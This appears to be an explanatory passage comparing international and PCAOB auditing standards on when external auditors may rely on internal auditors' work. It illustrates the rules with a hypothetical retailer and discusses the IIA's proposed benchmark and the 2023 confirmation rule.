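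The difference between the standards matters most for a skilled team with poor habits. For example, internal auditors may know their company's warehouses well and find real problems, but keep notes on loose paper and never review one another's work. Under ISA 610, they fail the third test, which requires a systematic and disciplined approach, so the external auditor cannot use any of their work. Under AS 2605, the external auditor weighs their poor documentation against their experience when deciding whether they are competent enough.

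The stricter international rule probably has little downside in a case like this, because an external auditor who wanted to use the team's work would later have to examine it, and loose notes would make that hard. The main benefit of a separate test is that experience and qualifications can't offset a complete lack of method.

### The IIA's proposed benchmark

In its paper *PCAOB Auditing Standard 2605*, the IIA argues that external auditors should stop weighing these factors case by case and instead measure competence and objectivity against "one criterion", conformance with its Global Internal Audit Standards. The IIA issued these standards in January 2024, and they took effect a year later.

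The standards include mandatory requirements on objectivity and competence. The competence requirements cover skills suited to the position, responsibilities that match experience, and continuing education. Standard 8.4 requires a qualified, independent assessor to carry out an external quality assessment at least once every five years, though a function can instead assess itself and have an independent person evaluate the result. A function that passes has shown an outsider that it meets the requirements, and the institute argues that the external auditor can rely on that finding instead of a subjective judgment.

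The institute proposed several changes to AS 2605 to bring this about. Under a new sentence in paragraph .05, the external auditor "ordinarily should ensure" that the function has passed an external quality assessment. Paragraph .09 would list the CIA and Certified Public Accountant qualifications as examples of professional certification.

In its letter of August 2026, the IIA proposes a softer version of the first change, describing the assessment as "a basis on which the external auditor may evaluate the function". It still asks the PCAOB to require evaluation against the IIA's standards and to replace the current criteria, which it calls subjective.

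The IIA has long wanted a reference to its standards. IIA Nederland's *IIA response to IFAC draft standards 610 and 315* (2010) told members that the global response to the IAASB's draft would ask for one. The list of factors in the final ISA 610 mentions the standards of "relevant professional bodies" without naming any body, and treats external assessments as one thing those bodies may require. The IIA now recommends ISA 610 to the PCAOB as a model, but copying ISA 610 would not give the IIA the benchmark it is asking for.

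### How much a passed assessment shows

The five-year interval is a weakness. If companies have their assessments exactly five years apart, the latest one will on average be about two and a half years old when an external auditor reads it. The retailer might have passed in 2022 and since lost its head of internal audit and four of the six internal audit staff. The wording proposed for paragraph .05 also doesn't cover a new function that has followed the standards for several years but isn't yet due for its first assessment.

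The IIA told the PCAOB in May 2026 that its standards also require every internal audit function to maintain a quality assurance and improvement programme that includes periodic internal assessments. This helps because an external auditor could read those from the years between external assessments. But the assessors work for the same company, often in the same function, so the most recent evidence is also the least independent. The external auditor would still need to ask who has left and what has changed.

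A more serious difficulty is that general conformance is a poor guide to skill at a particular task. The retailer's IT specialists could do very well in an external assessment, since their skills suit their usual work and their planning, files and reviews may all be in order. An external auditor could learn little from that result about whether the specialists can judge the selling price of 10,000 ageing phones.

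Only the external auditor can compare the internal auditors' skills with the work that the audit needs. The institute could fairly reply that its standards require skills that suit the position and responsibilities that match experience, so a function that followed them would not give the valuation review to an IT specialist. But an outside assessor judges the function in general and may never look at a valuation file. The assessor also does not know which work an external auditor will want to use two years later.

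The IIA's claim that an external assessment "eliminates subjective evaluations" is also too strong, because somebody would still have to judge whether a function's training is adequate and its reviews are thorough. Under the proposal, an assessor would make those judgments first, and the external auditor would receive the result. The judgments might become more consistent, since assessors at different companies would start from the same text.

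Consistency also has some value for regulators, because PCAOB inspectors may later ask whether an audit firm was right to rely on internal auditors. The IIA argued in September 2026 that a common benchmark would give inspectors a "consistent, verifiable basis" for answering. Inspectors could verify that a file contains a passed assessment, but firms might then treat that document as the whole evaluation. The earlier inspection finding was that some firms had barely considered competence for the specific task, and a certificate of general conformance would make that omission easier to overlook.

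The institute also has an interest in the outcome. It writes the standards that would become the benchmark, and it awards, for a fee, one of the certificates that it wants AS 2605 to name. Both would become more valuable if external auditors had to consider them.

The institute replies that it developed the standards over several years with extensive public comment from around the world. IESBA, the accountants' ethics board, was among the outsiders who responded to the consultation, and it commended the institute for making the proposed standards clearer. The proposed text also lists the CPA qualification, which the institute doesn't award, and ends the list with "etc." Accountants can't fairly object to a profession writing rules about itself, either, since AS 2605 began as SAS No. 65, which their own professional body wrote.

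Public consultation is a good reason to take the standards seriously, but it doesn't determine who should control the benchmark. The IIA lists as an advantage that AS 2605 would stay aligned with "any future IIA standards" on objectivity. A private membership body could then change part of the test in American public-company audits without a decision by the PCAOB. The board could avoid this by citing a fixed edition of the standards, but the reference would go out of date, which is the IIA's complaint about the present text.

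One proposed amendment would add to paragraph .03 that internal auditors "must comply" with the institute's standards. AS 2605 is an odd place for this requirement because it sets duties for external auditors, not internal ones.

The institute also stresses that "reliance is not delegation": the external auditor would remain solely responsible for the opinion and would need as much evidence as before. This answers the fear that external auditors would hand over their responsibility, but not the doubt about whether a passed assessment is good evidence of competence. None of the institute's submissions to the PCAOB in 2026 compares the work of functions that passed with that of functions that failed or had no assessment. Such a comparison would help more than further argument about the wording.

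### Audit firms and investors

Audit firms don't seem to share the institute's urgency. The PCAOB (2026) lists 35 letters in response to its consultation on standard setting, including some from the largest accounting firms and from investor bodies such as the CFA Institute. The Center for Audit Quality represents audit firms, and its *Comment Letter to the PCAOB on Standard Setting* (2026) gives priority to fraud and breaches of law, auditor independence, going concern, and research on data and technology. Grant Thornton's *PCAOB standard setting* lists similar main topics. Internal audit appears in neither summary. This is weak evidence of opposition, because the PCAOB hadn't proposed internal audit as a focus area and the firms were mostly responding to the areas it had proposed.

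A benchmark would make audit firms' decisions easier to defend to inspectors, but it might also lead clients to argue that they are entitled to a cheaper audit because their internal audit function has passed an assessment.

Investors ultimately pay when two sets of auditors repeat the same work, and the IIA argues that clearer criteria would reduce this duplication. But investors also bear the loss if an external auditor accepts a certificate and misses a $300,000 error in the value of the phones.

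The PCAOB could keep most of the benefit with a more modest amendment that requires external auditors to obtain the latest external assessment where one exists, read its findings and ask what has changed since. The assessment would be most useful as evidence of the internal audit function's methods, which is roughly how ISA 610 treats it. The external auditor would still have to decide whether these internal auditors can do the specific work that the audit would use.

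## How the tests decide how much work can be used

An internal audit function must pass all three tests before the external auditor can use its work. If it passes, the strength of its objectivity and competence also helps determine how much of that work the external auditor can use.

### The gate

Under paragraph 16 of ISA 610, the external auditor must not use the internal audit function's work if the function's position in the company doesn't adequately support objectivity, if it lacks sufficient competence, or if it has no systematic and disciplined approach. Any one of these failures rules out all of the function's work, including simple checks of invoices. The IAASB explains that the risks to the quality of the work may then be too great for any of it to serve as audit evidence.

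When internal auditors fail the tests, the external auditor can still follow up on problems they report, since these may show where the accounts are wrong. If they report that $300,000 of stock is missing from one warehouse, the external auditor should look into it. But the external auditor can't skip visits to other warehouses on the grounds that the same internal auditors found nothing wrong there.

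AS 2605 is less explicit about this threshold than ISA 610. Under paragraph .11, in the PCAOB's *Auditing Standards*, an external auditor who finds the internal auditors "sufficiently competent and objective" goes on to consider how their work may affect the audit. The paragraph clearly implies, but doesn't state, that the external auditor should otherwise not use their work. For audits of internal control, a note to paragraph .18 of AS 2201 states explicitly that the external auditor should not use the work of people with low objectivity or low competence.

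### Why one strength can't offset another weakness

Under paragraph A9 of the IAASB's ISA 610, strong support for objectivity cannot compensate for insufficient competence, or vice versa. The PCAOB has the same rule in its note to AS 2201.

Neither body gives much of a reason, but simple arithmetic suggests one. An external auditor who relies on internal auditors will hear about missing stock only if they find it and report it. Suppose a highly skilled but compromised team finds 95% of losses and reports 20% of those it finds. The external auditor hears about 19% of the losses (0.95 × 0.20). The result is the same for an honest but unskilled team that finds 20% and reports 95% of those. If a team finds 60% and reports 60% of those, the external auditor hears about 36%, nearly twice as many, even though the average of the team's two rates is only slightly higher (60% compared with 57.5%).

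More skill barely helps the compromised team. Even if it found every loss, the external auditor would hear about only 20% of them. These percentages are invented, but whenever a finding has to pass two stages and one is very weak, improving the other helps little.

Skill could even make the compromised team more dangerous, because its members know which warehouse to leave out of the plan and can write a convincing file about the ones they visited. The unskilled team's mistakes are easier to catch, since nobody is hiding them and a few recounts would probably reveal them. But its members may report in good faith that everything is fine because they missed a problem, and the external auditor wouldn't learn about it from them.

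The rule looks harsh when the compromised team checks something that nobody seems to want to distort. Suppose the retailer's finance director sets the internal auditors' pay and rewrites their reports on stock write-downs. He may not care whether the company really bought the four forklift trucks in its records. Under ISA 610, the external auditor still can't use the team's work on the forklifts, because the function as a whole has failed.

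The rule is probably still right, because external auditors often don't know where management's interests lie. A finance director who wants to raise this year's profit could record repair bills as purchases of new equipment, which spreads the cost over several years. The equipment records would then be among those he least wanted internal auditors to question.

The honest but unskilled team may still pass if the company gives it only simple tasks, such as matching invoices to deliveries, and it does them properly.

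### The scale

Once a function has passed, the external auditor compares its work with the audit plan and decides how much to use. Under paragraph 18 of ISA 610, the external auditor plans to use less of the work, and do more directly, in four circumstances:

- the work involves more judgment, either in planning and performing the procedures or in evaluating the evidence
- the assessed risk of material misstatement is higher for the assertion in question
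- the function's position and policies give weaker support to objectivity
- the function is less competent.

The systematic and disciplined approach isn't on this list. The IAASB describes objectivity and competence as a continuum but treats this third test as yes or no, so under paragraph 18 an auditor can't rely more on a function just because it is unusually methodical.

Deciding whether next year's sales forecast is realistic takes much more judgment than checking that an invoice matches a delivery note, and two capable people may disagree about the forecast. Most of the IAASB's examples of usable work are simpler tasks, such as testing controls, observing stock counts, tracing transactions through the accounting system and testing compliance with regulations. The IAASB also allows external auditors to use internal auditors' reviews of smaller subsidiaries in some circumstances.

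The IAASB gives two reasons for using less of the internal auditors' work as risk rises. Riskier assertions often call for more judgment, and they require more persuasive evidence. The second reason follows from the audit risk formula. Suppose the internal auditors' work has a 30% chance of missing a material error, and the external auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%. If the risk of material misstatement is 10%, relying on that work alone gives an audit risk of 3%, which is low enough. If the risk of material misstatement is 80%, the same work gives an audit risk of 24%. To reduce that to 5%, the external auditor's own tests would have to catch about four in five of the errors that the internal auditors missed.

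Under paragraph .20 of AS 2605, the external auditor considers the materiality of the amounts, the risk of material misstatement, and the subjectivity involved in evaluating the evidence. The auditor needs to do more direct testing as the amounts become more material and either the risk or the subjectivity increases. According to a footnote, evidence about existence is generally objective, while evidence about valuation and disclosure often requires more subjective evaluation.

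Paragraph .20 doesn't mention objectivity and competence because the external auditor has already assessed them in light of how much the work is meant to affect the audit. AS 2201 does include them directly, allowing the external auditor to use more of people's work the more competent and objective they are. The riskier the control, the more of the testing the external auditor has to do personally.

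### The two ends of the scale

Under paragraph .22 of AS 2605, the external auditor may not need to test an assertion at all if the amounts are less material and the risk or subjectivity is low. After considering the internal auditors' results, the external auditor may decide that audit risk is already acceptable. The PCAOB's examples are the existence of prepaid assets, such as rent paid in advance, and of fixed-asset additions, meaning newly bought equipment and buildings. An older PCAOB text also listed cash, which the board removed in 2023. The external auditor must still evaluate the internal auditors' work before relying on it this heavily.

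When an amount is material and the risk or subjectivity is high, internal audit work can never be enough on its own. Paragraph .21 requires the external auditor to test assertions about such amounts directly, while still considering what the internal auditors found. Examples include valuations that depend on significant estimates, and the existence and disclosure of transactions with related parties, such as a company owned by the chief executive's brother.

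Many assertions fall between these paragraphs. The retailer's stock is a large amount, but the risk that the goods don't exist might be moderate and the evidence fairly objective. Under AS 2605, the external auditor has to go back to the general factors in paragraph .20. The IAASB gives more help. It says that where the risk is "other than low", internal audit work alone is unlikely to remove the need for some direct testing. An external auditor who follows that guidance would normally visit at least a few warehouses.

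ISA 610 sets a further limit for significant risks, which are those that require special attention in the audit. For these risks, the external auditor can use internal audit work only for procedures that involve limited judgment.

### Four areas at the retailer

Suppose the retailer's internal auditors pass all three tests comfortably and don't share in the profit bonus. The external auditor is planning work in four areas. The hours below are illustrative, because neither standard sets percentages for how much internal audit work the external auditor can use or how much time this should save.

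| Area | Hours without internal audit's work | Direct testing | Checking internal audit's work | Hours saved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Payroll controls | 100 | 25 | 15 | 60 |
| Existence of fixed-asset additions | 40 | 0 | 8 | 32 |
| Revenue cut-off | 120 | 90 | 12 | 18 |
| Goodwill impairment | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 340 | 195 | 35 | 110 |

The retailer pays 3,000 people every month through one payroll system. The internal auditors tested whether managers had approved new employees and pay rises, and whether the system stopped paying people who had left. Because the payments are much alike and the tests need little judgment, the external auditor uses most of the results and tests a smaller sample directly.

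Internal auditors at American public companies do a lot of this kind of work. The IIA cites a 2025 KPMG study in which most respondents spent more than 60% of their internal audit hours on compliance with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires public companies to report on their financial controls. How much of that work the external auditor can use depends on the risk of the control being tested. Under AS 2201, the external auditor would personally do more of the testing of a control over unusual year-end accounting entries than of the approval of a shop assistant's wages, because the first carries more risk.

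**Fixed-asset additions.** The retailer recorded $900,000 of new shelving and forklift trucks. The internal auditors found the items in the warehouses and matched them to invoices. The amount is small beside $40 million of stock, the items are hard to lose, and confirming that they exist takes little judgment. The external auditor therefore checks the internal auditors' work and does no separate testing of existence. The 40 hours don't cover testing whether some of the $900,000 should have been recorded as repairs.

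**Revenue cut-off.** Auditors test cut-off to check that each sale is recorded in the year it took place. The retailer also sells in bulk to other shops. Its managers earn bonuses if profit reaches a target, so they have a reason to record January's sales in December. The external auditor treats the risk of early recording as significant.

The internal auditors compared dispatch dates with invoice dates for 80 shipments. This comparison takes limited judgment, so the external auditor can use it. But the external auditor chooses and tests the largest late sales directly, and reads the contracts to see whether any buyer could return the goods. Using the internal auditors' work saves only 18 of the 120 hours.

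Good internal audit work can lead the external auditor to rely less on internal audit in an area where it found a problem. If the internal auditors found three December invoices for goods that left in January, the external auditor would probably raise the assessed risk and do more direct testing. The IAASB allows for this kind of reassessment.

**Goodwill impairment.** When the retailer bought a chain of phone shops, it paid more than the chain's separate assets were worth after deducting its debts. The excess is goodwill, and the retailer has to write it down if the chain's value falls below the amount recorded in the accounts. Suppose the accounts record the chain at $35 million, including goodwill. Management expects it to produce $3 million in cash next year, growing by 2% a year indefinitely, and discounts future cash at 10% a year. The chain is worth $3 million ÷ (0.10 − 0.02), or $37.5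 million, so no write-down is necessary. At a discount rate of 11%, it is worth $33.3 million, and the retailer has to write off about $1.7 million.

The external auditor could use the internal auditors' confirmation that the spreadsheet divides correctly, but could repeat the calculation in about the time it takes to review their work. Most of the 80 hours go to judging whether the forecast and the discount rate are reasonable, which the external auditor can't leave to anyone in the company.

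These figures depend on the quality of the internal audit function. If it reported to the chief operating officer and had barely enough safeguards, the external auditor might save 60 hours in total instead of 110. If the safeguards fell slightly short, the auditor would save nothing. A small difference of opinion about whether support for objectivity is "adequate" could therefore add 60 hours to the external auditor's work, which is a reason to be wary when a firm decides that a borderline function passes.

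### The external auditor's share of the whole audit

Decisions that are reasonable one at a time can add up to too much reliance. Suppose the retailer's audit includes ten more low-risk areas that would each take 40 hours, and the external auditor treats them all like the fixed-asset additions. The external auditor could defend each decision, but direct testing across all fourteen areas would total 195 hours, compared with the 740 hours the firm would have needed without internal audit's work.

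Paragraph 19 of ISA 610 addresses this problem by requiring the external auditor to consider whether, in aggregate, the planned use of internal audit's work would still leave the firm "sufficiently involved in the audit", given its sole responsibility for the opinion. The IAASB doesn't define "sufficiently", and hours are only a rough guide. A firm that spent its 195 hours on revenue and goodwill might know the most important parts of the accounts very well but have seen almost nothing first-hand in the other areas. It might then decide to test several of those areas directly, even though each is low-risk.

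The external auditor also has to tell those charged with governance how it plans to use internal audit's work. The audit committee can then ask whether the external auditor is doing enough itself.

### How auditors weigh the factors

Neither standard ranks objectivity above competence or gives either a numerical weight. Researchers have studied how external auditors weigh the two in practice, usually alongside the quality of the internal auditors' work.

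In *A hierarchical approach to the external auditor's evaluation*, Messier and Schneider (1988) studied 22 audit supervisors and managers using the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which turns comparisons between pairs of factors into weights. Competence ranked as the most important factor, followed by objectivity and work performed. But the weights on more detailed attributes varied a lot among participants, which the researchers took as a sign of low agreement about which attributes matter most.

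A more recent experiment found that the three factors had much more similar influence. In *How External Auditors Evaluate Internal Audit Effectiveness* (Al-Sukker, Ross and colleagues, 2024), 35 external auditors in Jordan read eight descriptions of an internal audit function and rated its effectiveness in each case on a seven-point scale. The descriptions covered every combination of better or worse than usual objectivity, competence and work performance. Work performance accounted for 36.57% of the influence on the auditors' ratings, objectivity for 33.01% and competence for 30.40%.

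Earlier studies don't settle which factor matters most to auditors either. In the eleven that Al-Sukker and colleagues compare, work performance ranked first in five, competence in four and objectivity in three, counting one tie twice. The studies come from several countries and define the factors differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

The auditors in the Jordanian study seem to have let strengths in some factors partly make up for weaknesses in others. About 23% of the total effect came from interactions, where the influence of one factor depended on the level of another. If the auditors had treated the factors as a gate, giving a good rating only when all three were strong and the same bad rating in the other seven cases, interactions would have accounted for four-sevenths of the effect, or 57%. This doesn't show that they would break the no-offset rule, because they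 were rating effectiveness, not deciding whether to use the work.

*External Auditors' Evaluation of the Internal Audit Function* (2017) compared auditors' judgments with a mathematical model for combining evidence about the same three factors. No single factor dominated in every case. The auditors gave negative evidence less weight than the model did, and they struggled to combine the factors consistently when the evidence conflicted. A highly competent team whose objectivity is compromised presents this kind of conflict, so a firm rule against letting one factor offset another may be useful even to experienced auditors.

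The low agreement in the 1988 study gives some support to the IIA's complaint that the criteria in AS 2605 are subjective. But a common benchmark for internal audit functions would address only part of the problem. Two firms could agree that the retailer's internal auditors are excellent and still disagree about how risky its revenue cut-off is, and therefore about how much of their work to use there.

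## Judgments and procedures the external auditor must keep

However good the internal auditors are, both standards require the external auditor to make the judgments that the audit opinion depends on. The PCAOB also requires the external auditor to perform three steps in the routine task of writing to a company's banks and customers.

### The two lists

Paragraph 18 of ISA 610 requires the external auditor to make "all significant judgments" in the audit, and paragraph A19 gives examples. Paragraph .19 of AS 2605 lists judgments that "should always be those of the auditor".

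| The question | ISA 610 | AS 2605 |
|---|---|---|
| How likely are the statements to be wrong? | Risks of material misstatement | Inherent and control risks |
| Is an error large enough to matter? | Not listed | Materiality of misstatements |
| Has there been enough testing? | Sufficiency of tests | Sufficiency of tests |
| Can the company stay in business? | Use of the going concern assumption | Not listed |
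| Are the major estimates reasonable? | Significant accounting estimates | Significant accounting estimates |
| Do readers get enough information? | Adequacy of disclosures | Not listed |
| Does anything else affect the audit report? | Other matters affecting the report | Other matters affecting the report |

The gaps between the two lists matter less than they seem to. The IAASB's list only gives examples of significant judgments, and deciding whether an error is material is one on any ordinary reading. The PCAOB's last item covers going concern and disclosure, because serious doubts about either would change the auditor's report.

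Paragraph .19 has a new footnote for audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2024, but the list of judgments has not changed. The footnote gives "judgment" the same meaning as "professional judgment" in AS 1000, a standard on auditors' general responsibilities. AS 1000 replaced four older standards, according to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024).

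AS 1000 defines professional judgment as applying relevant training, knowledge and experience to make informed decisions. Internal auditors may have all of these, so the definition doesn't explain why the external auditor must keep the judgments. AS 1000 does make the engagement partner, who leads the audit for the firm, responsible for determining that the significant judgments behind the report are appropriate and that the evidence supports them.

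### Why the external auditor keeps each judgment

When a risk assessment is too low, the external auditor who relies on it does less testing and so is less likely to discover the mistake. Suppose the retailer's internal auditors put the risk of early-recorded sales at 10% when it is really 80%. An external auditor who accepted their figure, and was willing to run an audit risk of 5%, could use tests with a 50% chance of missing an error. The real audit risk would be 40%.

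Materiality depends on what matters to people outside the company. The missing $300,000 of stock is only about 1.5% of the retailer's $20.2 million profit, but recording the loss takes profit below the $20 million at which managers earn their bonuses. An investor might well care about that. If the internal auditors decided whether the error was material, they would be working alongside managers who stood to lose their bonuses if it was.

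The external auditor must decide whether enough testing has been done, because that decision determines how much risk of a wrong opinion to accept, and the external auditor bears that risk. If internal auditors made the decision after doing some of the tests themselves, they would also be approving their own work.

A company normally prepares its accounts on the assumption that it will stay in business for the foreseeable future. Suppose the retailer needs a new bank loan by June to survive. A warning in the audit report could make the bank less willing to lend, so internal auditors might risk their own jobs by deciding that the warning was necessary.

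Disclosures are for readers who know only what the company publishes. Internal auditors may find a note about a legal dispute clear because they already know the details it leaves out.

The external auditor keeps the decision in each case but can still ask internal auditors what they know. For example, if internal auditors think the sales manager is under pressure to meet the profit target, the external auditor should want to know that before assessing the risk.

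### Testing the boundary on an impairment estimate

The goodwill in the retailer's phone-shop chain helps show where the boundary lies. Management's forecast of $3 million in cash next year puts the chain's value at $37.5 million, against $35 million in the accounts. Suppose the internal auditors have tested the data behind the forecast by tracing last year's takings to bank statements, comparing the rents with the leases, and checking that the spreadsheet matches the budget the board approved.

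The external auditor can use this work, after the usual checks, because someone else can look up the right answer for each item. But an estimate based on accurate data can still be unreasonable. The leases show this year's rent, but not whether people will still buy phones in shops in five years. The external auditor has to decide whether the growth and discount rates are reasonable, whether the valuation method suits the chain, and whether management has been too optimistic overall.

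Some internal audit work is close to the boundary between factual work the external auditor can use and judgments the external auditor must make. Suppose the internal auditors compare management's past forecasts with the results and find that cash averaged 8% below forecast over three years. The comparison is factual, and the external auditor could use it. If next year's cash is also 8% below forecast, the chain will generate $2.76 million. On management's growth and discount rates, the chain is then worth $34.5 million and the retailer has to write off $500,000. The external auditor decides whether to expect the same shortfall again, because that is part of evaluating the estimate.

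Even a factual comparison can contain a judgment. The internal auditors might have left out a fourth year because a flood closed ten of the shops. That decision may be fair, but an external auditor who takes only the 8% figure accepts it without knowing it was made.

### Why a ban and not just a check

Both standards give the external auditor's responsibility for the opinion as the reason for reserving these judgments. A fuller argument needs three premises:

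1. The external auditor alone answers for the opinion.
2. Internal auditors are not independent of the company.
3. The external auditor can't verify a significant judgment by checking a sample of it.

The points about responsibility and independence are in paragraph 11 of ISA 610. The point about sampling is an inference that neither the IAASB nor the PCAOB states, but the argument depends on it.

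The external auditor's sole responsibility isn't enough to justify a ban on using internal auditors' work. The external auditor is just as responsible for its conclusion on the stock figure, and can still use the internal auditors' counts. People who are responsible for a result often let others do part of the work and then check it.

The stock count and the discount rate differ in how the external auditor can check them. If internal auditors count 400 shelves, the external auditor can recount 20, and a close match is some evidence about the other 380. But there is only one discount rate for the phone shops, and to check it the external auditor has to judge what a reasonable rate would be, which is the same judgment the internal auditors made. Lack of independence doesn't explain the difference, because the internal auditors who counted the stock weren't independent either.

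Bias is also harder to detect in a judgment. An internal auditor under pressure might avoid a write-off by accepting a discount rate of 10% when she would otherwise have chosen 11%. Both rates may be defensible, so nobody can point to an error.

Together, the three premises make a fairly strong case for the ban. Without it, the external auditor would be basing its opinion on a judgment by the company's employees, with no quick way to tell whether the company's interests had influenced that judgment. The ban also adds less work than it might seem to, because checking the judgment properly would take about as long as making it.

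The sampling premise has exceptions. Internal auditors who review estimates every year build up a record, and an external auditor could compare ten years of their judgments with later outcomes. But the external auditor must give an opinion on this year's accounts before the outcomes of this year's estimates are known. Smaller judgments, such as which shelves to count, can also be hard to check, and for those the standards limit reliance without banning it. How much reliance is allowed therefore depends heavily on which judgments count as "significant", and two firms could reasonably disagree about which do.

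### A fully objective and competent function

Both standards require the external auditor to make the significant judgments in the audit, even if the retailer's internal auditors are completely objective and as skilled as anyone at the external firm. Greater objectivity and competence let the external auditor use more of the internal auditors' other work.

External auditors can only infer that internal auditors are objective, and investors know even less about them. If external auditors could be certain, the case for the ban would be weaker, because they could rule out hidden bias. But external auditors must also appear independent, and a reasonable investor might doubt an opinion that rested on the judgments of the company's own staff, even if those judgments were sound.

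A second judgment would still have some value even if everyone knew the internal auditors were objective. Suppose, for illustration, that they accept 20% of bad estimates, and that the external auditor, working separately, also accepts 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only 4% of bad estimates. If the external auditor adopts the internal auditors' conclusions instead, the figure is 20%. The real benefit would be smaller than in this example because two auditors who read the same forecast will make some of the same mistakes.

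The ban therefore seems justified as a general rule, mainly because nobody can be sure that a given internal audit function is as good as this one. It would be harder to defend if external auditors could measure objectivity directly.

### Confirmation and the 2022 proposal

The external auditor also has to keep some procedures that need little judgment. One is confirmation, in which the auditor asks an outside party, such as a bank or a customer, to verify information in the company's records. American auditors have generally had to confirm customers' debts since 1939, according to the PCAOB (2023). The accounting profession introduced the requirement after the McKesson & Robbins case, in which auditors who hadn't used confirmation missed fraudulent inventory and customer debts.

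Suppose the retailer's records show that another shop owes it $20,000. A reply confirming the debt is good evidence only if it comes from that shop. Someone at the retailer who invented the debt could keep it off the list of items to confirm, send the request to an accomplice, or alter the reply. The external auditor must therefore control the process from start to finish.

Under the PCAOB's previous confirmation standard, this need for control did not rule out using internal auditors. In December 2022, the board proposed to bar them from selecting the items to confirm, sending the requests and receiving the replies. It argued that involving internal auditors or other employees in these steps would create a risk that someone would intercept and alter the messages.

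The IIA (2023) objected in a letter of 3 February that the proposal portrayed internal auditors as untrustworthy, though it acknowledged that they don't often take part in confirmation and that the change would have little effect on their services. The PCAOB had cited no example of internal auditors failing external auditors in the confirmation process, and the IIA had found none when it asked its members and others in the audit community.

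The IIA also saw a conflict with AS 2605, under which the external auditor assesses internal auditors' competence and objectivity before accepting their direct assistance. The proposal would decide whether internal auditors could assist before the external auditor had assessed them, yet it would still let external auditors use outside intermediaries to transmit requests and replies. The IIA asked the PCAOB to let external auditors keep deciding case by case.

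### How strong the objections were

The criticism about evidence was fair, because the PCAOB's reply to the comments on internal audit cited no case of internal auditors tampering with a confirmation. The inspection findings and enforcement cases it cited as reasons for a new confirmation standard concerned external auditors' own failures, such as not keeping control of the confirmation process.

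But the absence of known cases is only weak evidence that the practice was safe. The IIA itself said that internal auditors rarely did this work, so there were few opportunities for it to go wrong. Successful tampering might also never be discovered. Neither side had much evidence, and the choice was about who should bear the uncertainty. Banning a rare practice would burden companies little, while a forged reply could hide a fraud from investors.

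The alleged conflict with AS 2605 is less convincing. Paragraph .19 already barred internal auditors from making some judgments, however objective they were. The PCAOB extended this fixed limit to a task as simple as sending a letter. The IAASB's guidance on direct assistance also treats control of confirmation requests as unsuitable for internal auditors, so the IIA would not escape the restriction by persuading the PCAOB to copy ISA 610.

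The PCAOB received 46 comment letters on the whole proposal. The IIA (2023) counted 19 organisations and individuals whose letters supported the internal audit profession. Other commenters, including investor groups and audit firms, agreed with the restriction. A few said external auditors already didn't use internal auditors for these steps, though one said the rule would affect current practice.

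### The final rule

The PCAOB adopted the new standard on 28 September 2023 and kept the restriction but reworded it. Paragraph .15 of AS 2310 states that the external auditor should select the items, send the requests and receive the replies. The PCAOB said it had not meant to "cast doubt on the qualifications, competence, or objectivity of internal auditors".

The next day, the IIA (2023) welcomed the removal of what it called "problematic language". Internal auditors still can't carry out any of the three steps for the external auditor, so the institute mostly won a change in the PCAOB's wording.

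The rewording does make the rule easier to defend. No one else at the company, such as a finance clerk, can take over these steps either. The external auditor can want to communicate directly with the bank or customer without thinking badly of anyone at the company.

One of the PCAOB's examples fits this reading. If a bank doesn't reply to a request to confirm a balance, the external auditor may be able to verify it on the bank's secure website, and company staff may log in to show it. The external auditor has to establish that the website is genuine and then view the information directly. Company staff can take part because the external auditor doesn't have to rely on them to report the balance.

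### Whether the rule on intermediaries answers the IIA

Many banks won't reply to an auditor's letter. According to the PCAOB, most financial institutions respond only through a central process and an intermediary they specify, a third party that passes electronic requests and replies between the auditor and the bank.

Under Appendix B of AS 2310, the external auditor must understand the intermediary's controls against interception and alteration and determine whether they work. The auditor must also assess whether the company could override those controls, for example through ownership, a business relationship or a contractual right.

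If a control is weak, the external auditor may still be able to use the intermediary after doing other work to address the risk. In the PCAOB's example, an accountant reports a faulty access control, and the external auditor obtains computer logs showing that nobody had unauthorised access. But if the company can override the controls, the external auditor should not use the intermediary and has to contact the bank some other way or find different evidence.

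This suggests an answer to the IIA, although the PCAOB didn't give it when replying to the comments on internal audit. The company employs its internal auditors and can instruct or dismiss them. The external auditor would probably have to reject an outside intermediary that was so dependent on the company. If this inference is right, the rule is consistent, because it requires both to be beyond the company's control.

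The IIA could reply that external auditors assess each intermediary individually, while no internal audit function is assessed that way. An audit committee that controls internal auditors' pay and appointments may stop the finance director from interfering with their work. But Appendix B refers to the company's ability to override controls, not just management's, and the audit committee is part of the company, so it's hard to see how an in-house function could pass such an assessment.

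The case for excluding an outsourced internal audit function is less clear. A large contractor might depend very little on one client, have good controls over its messages, and be hard for the company to override. It would still be working for the company, whereas under AS 2310 the auditor or the confirming party engages the intermediary. Paragraph .15 excludes the contractor whether or not the company could easily override it.

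The comparison also doesn't support letting internal auditors choose which debts to confirm, because intermediaries transmit messages but don't make that choice. Appendix B answers most of the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't provide the evidence of past failures that the IIA asked for.

### What internal auditors can still do

Internal auditors can give direct assistance with other parts of the confirmation process. Suppose the shop replies that it owes $18,000, not $20,000. In a PCAOB example, a difference like this arises because the customer overpaid one invoice and applied the excess to another, while the company recorded it differently. Internal auditors could find the purchase orders and payment records, and the external auditor would decide whether these documents explain the difference.

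Internal auditors can also confirm customers' debts for their own purposes. Under paragraph .17 of AS 2605, the external auditor may consider the results and confirm fewer debts directly. It looks odd that the external auditor can take account of requests an internal auditor sent months earlier without supervision, when the new rule bars the external auditor from asking an internal auditor to send them under supervision.

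This is probably because her results only supplement the external auditor's evidence. AS 2310 still requires the external auditor to confirm customers' debts itself or get the information directly from an outside source. If experience shows that neither is feasible, the auditor must examine evidence from outside sources that the company holds, such as customers' payments. The internal auditors' replies might therefore reduce the number of requests from 60 to 40, but they couldn't replace the whole procedure.

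### The changes to AS 2605

The PCAOB made two related amendments to AS 2605 that apply to audits of fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025. One removed cash from paragraph .22's examples of assertions that the external auditor might not need to test directly. The new confirmation standard requires direct evidence about cash held by third parties, so keeping cash as an example could have confused auditors.

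One commenter objected that this change assumed cash always carries a heightened risk of fraud, and the PCAOB replied that it had not assumed this. An auditor who identifies a risk of material misstatement in cash must confirm the balance or get the information directly from a knowledgeable outside source. If the retailer's internal auditors have checked the bank reconciliations every month without finding an error, the external auditor can consider that work but still needs evidence from the bank.

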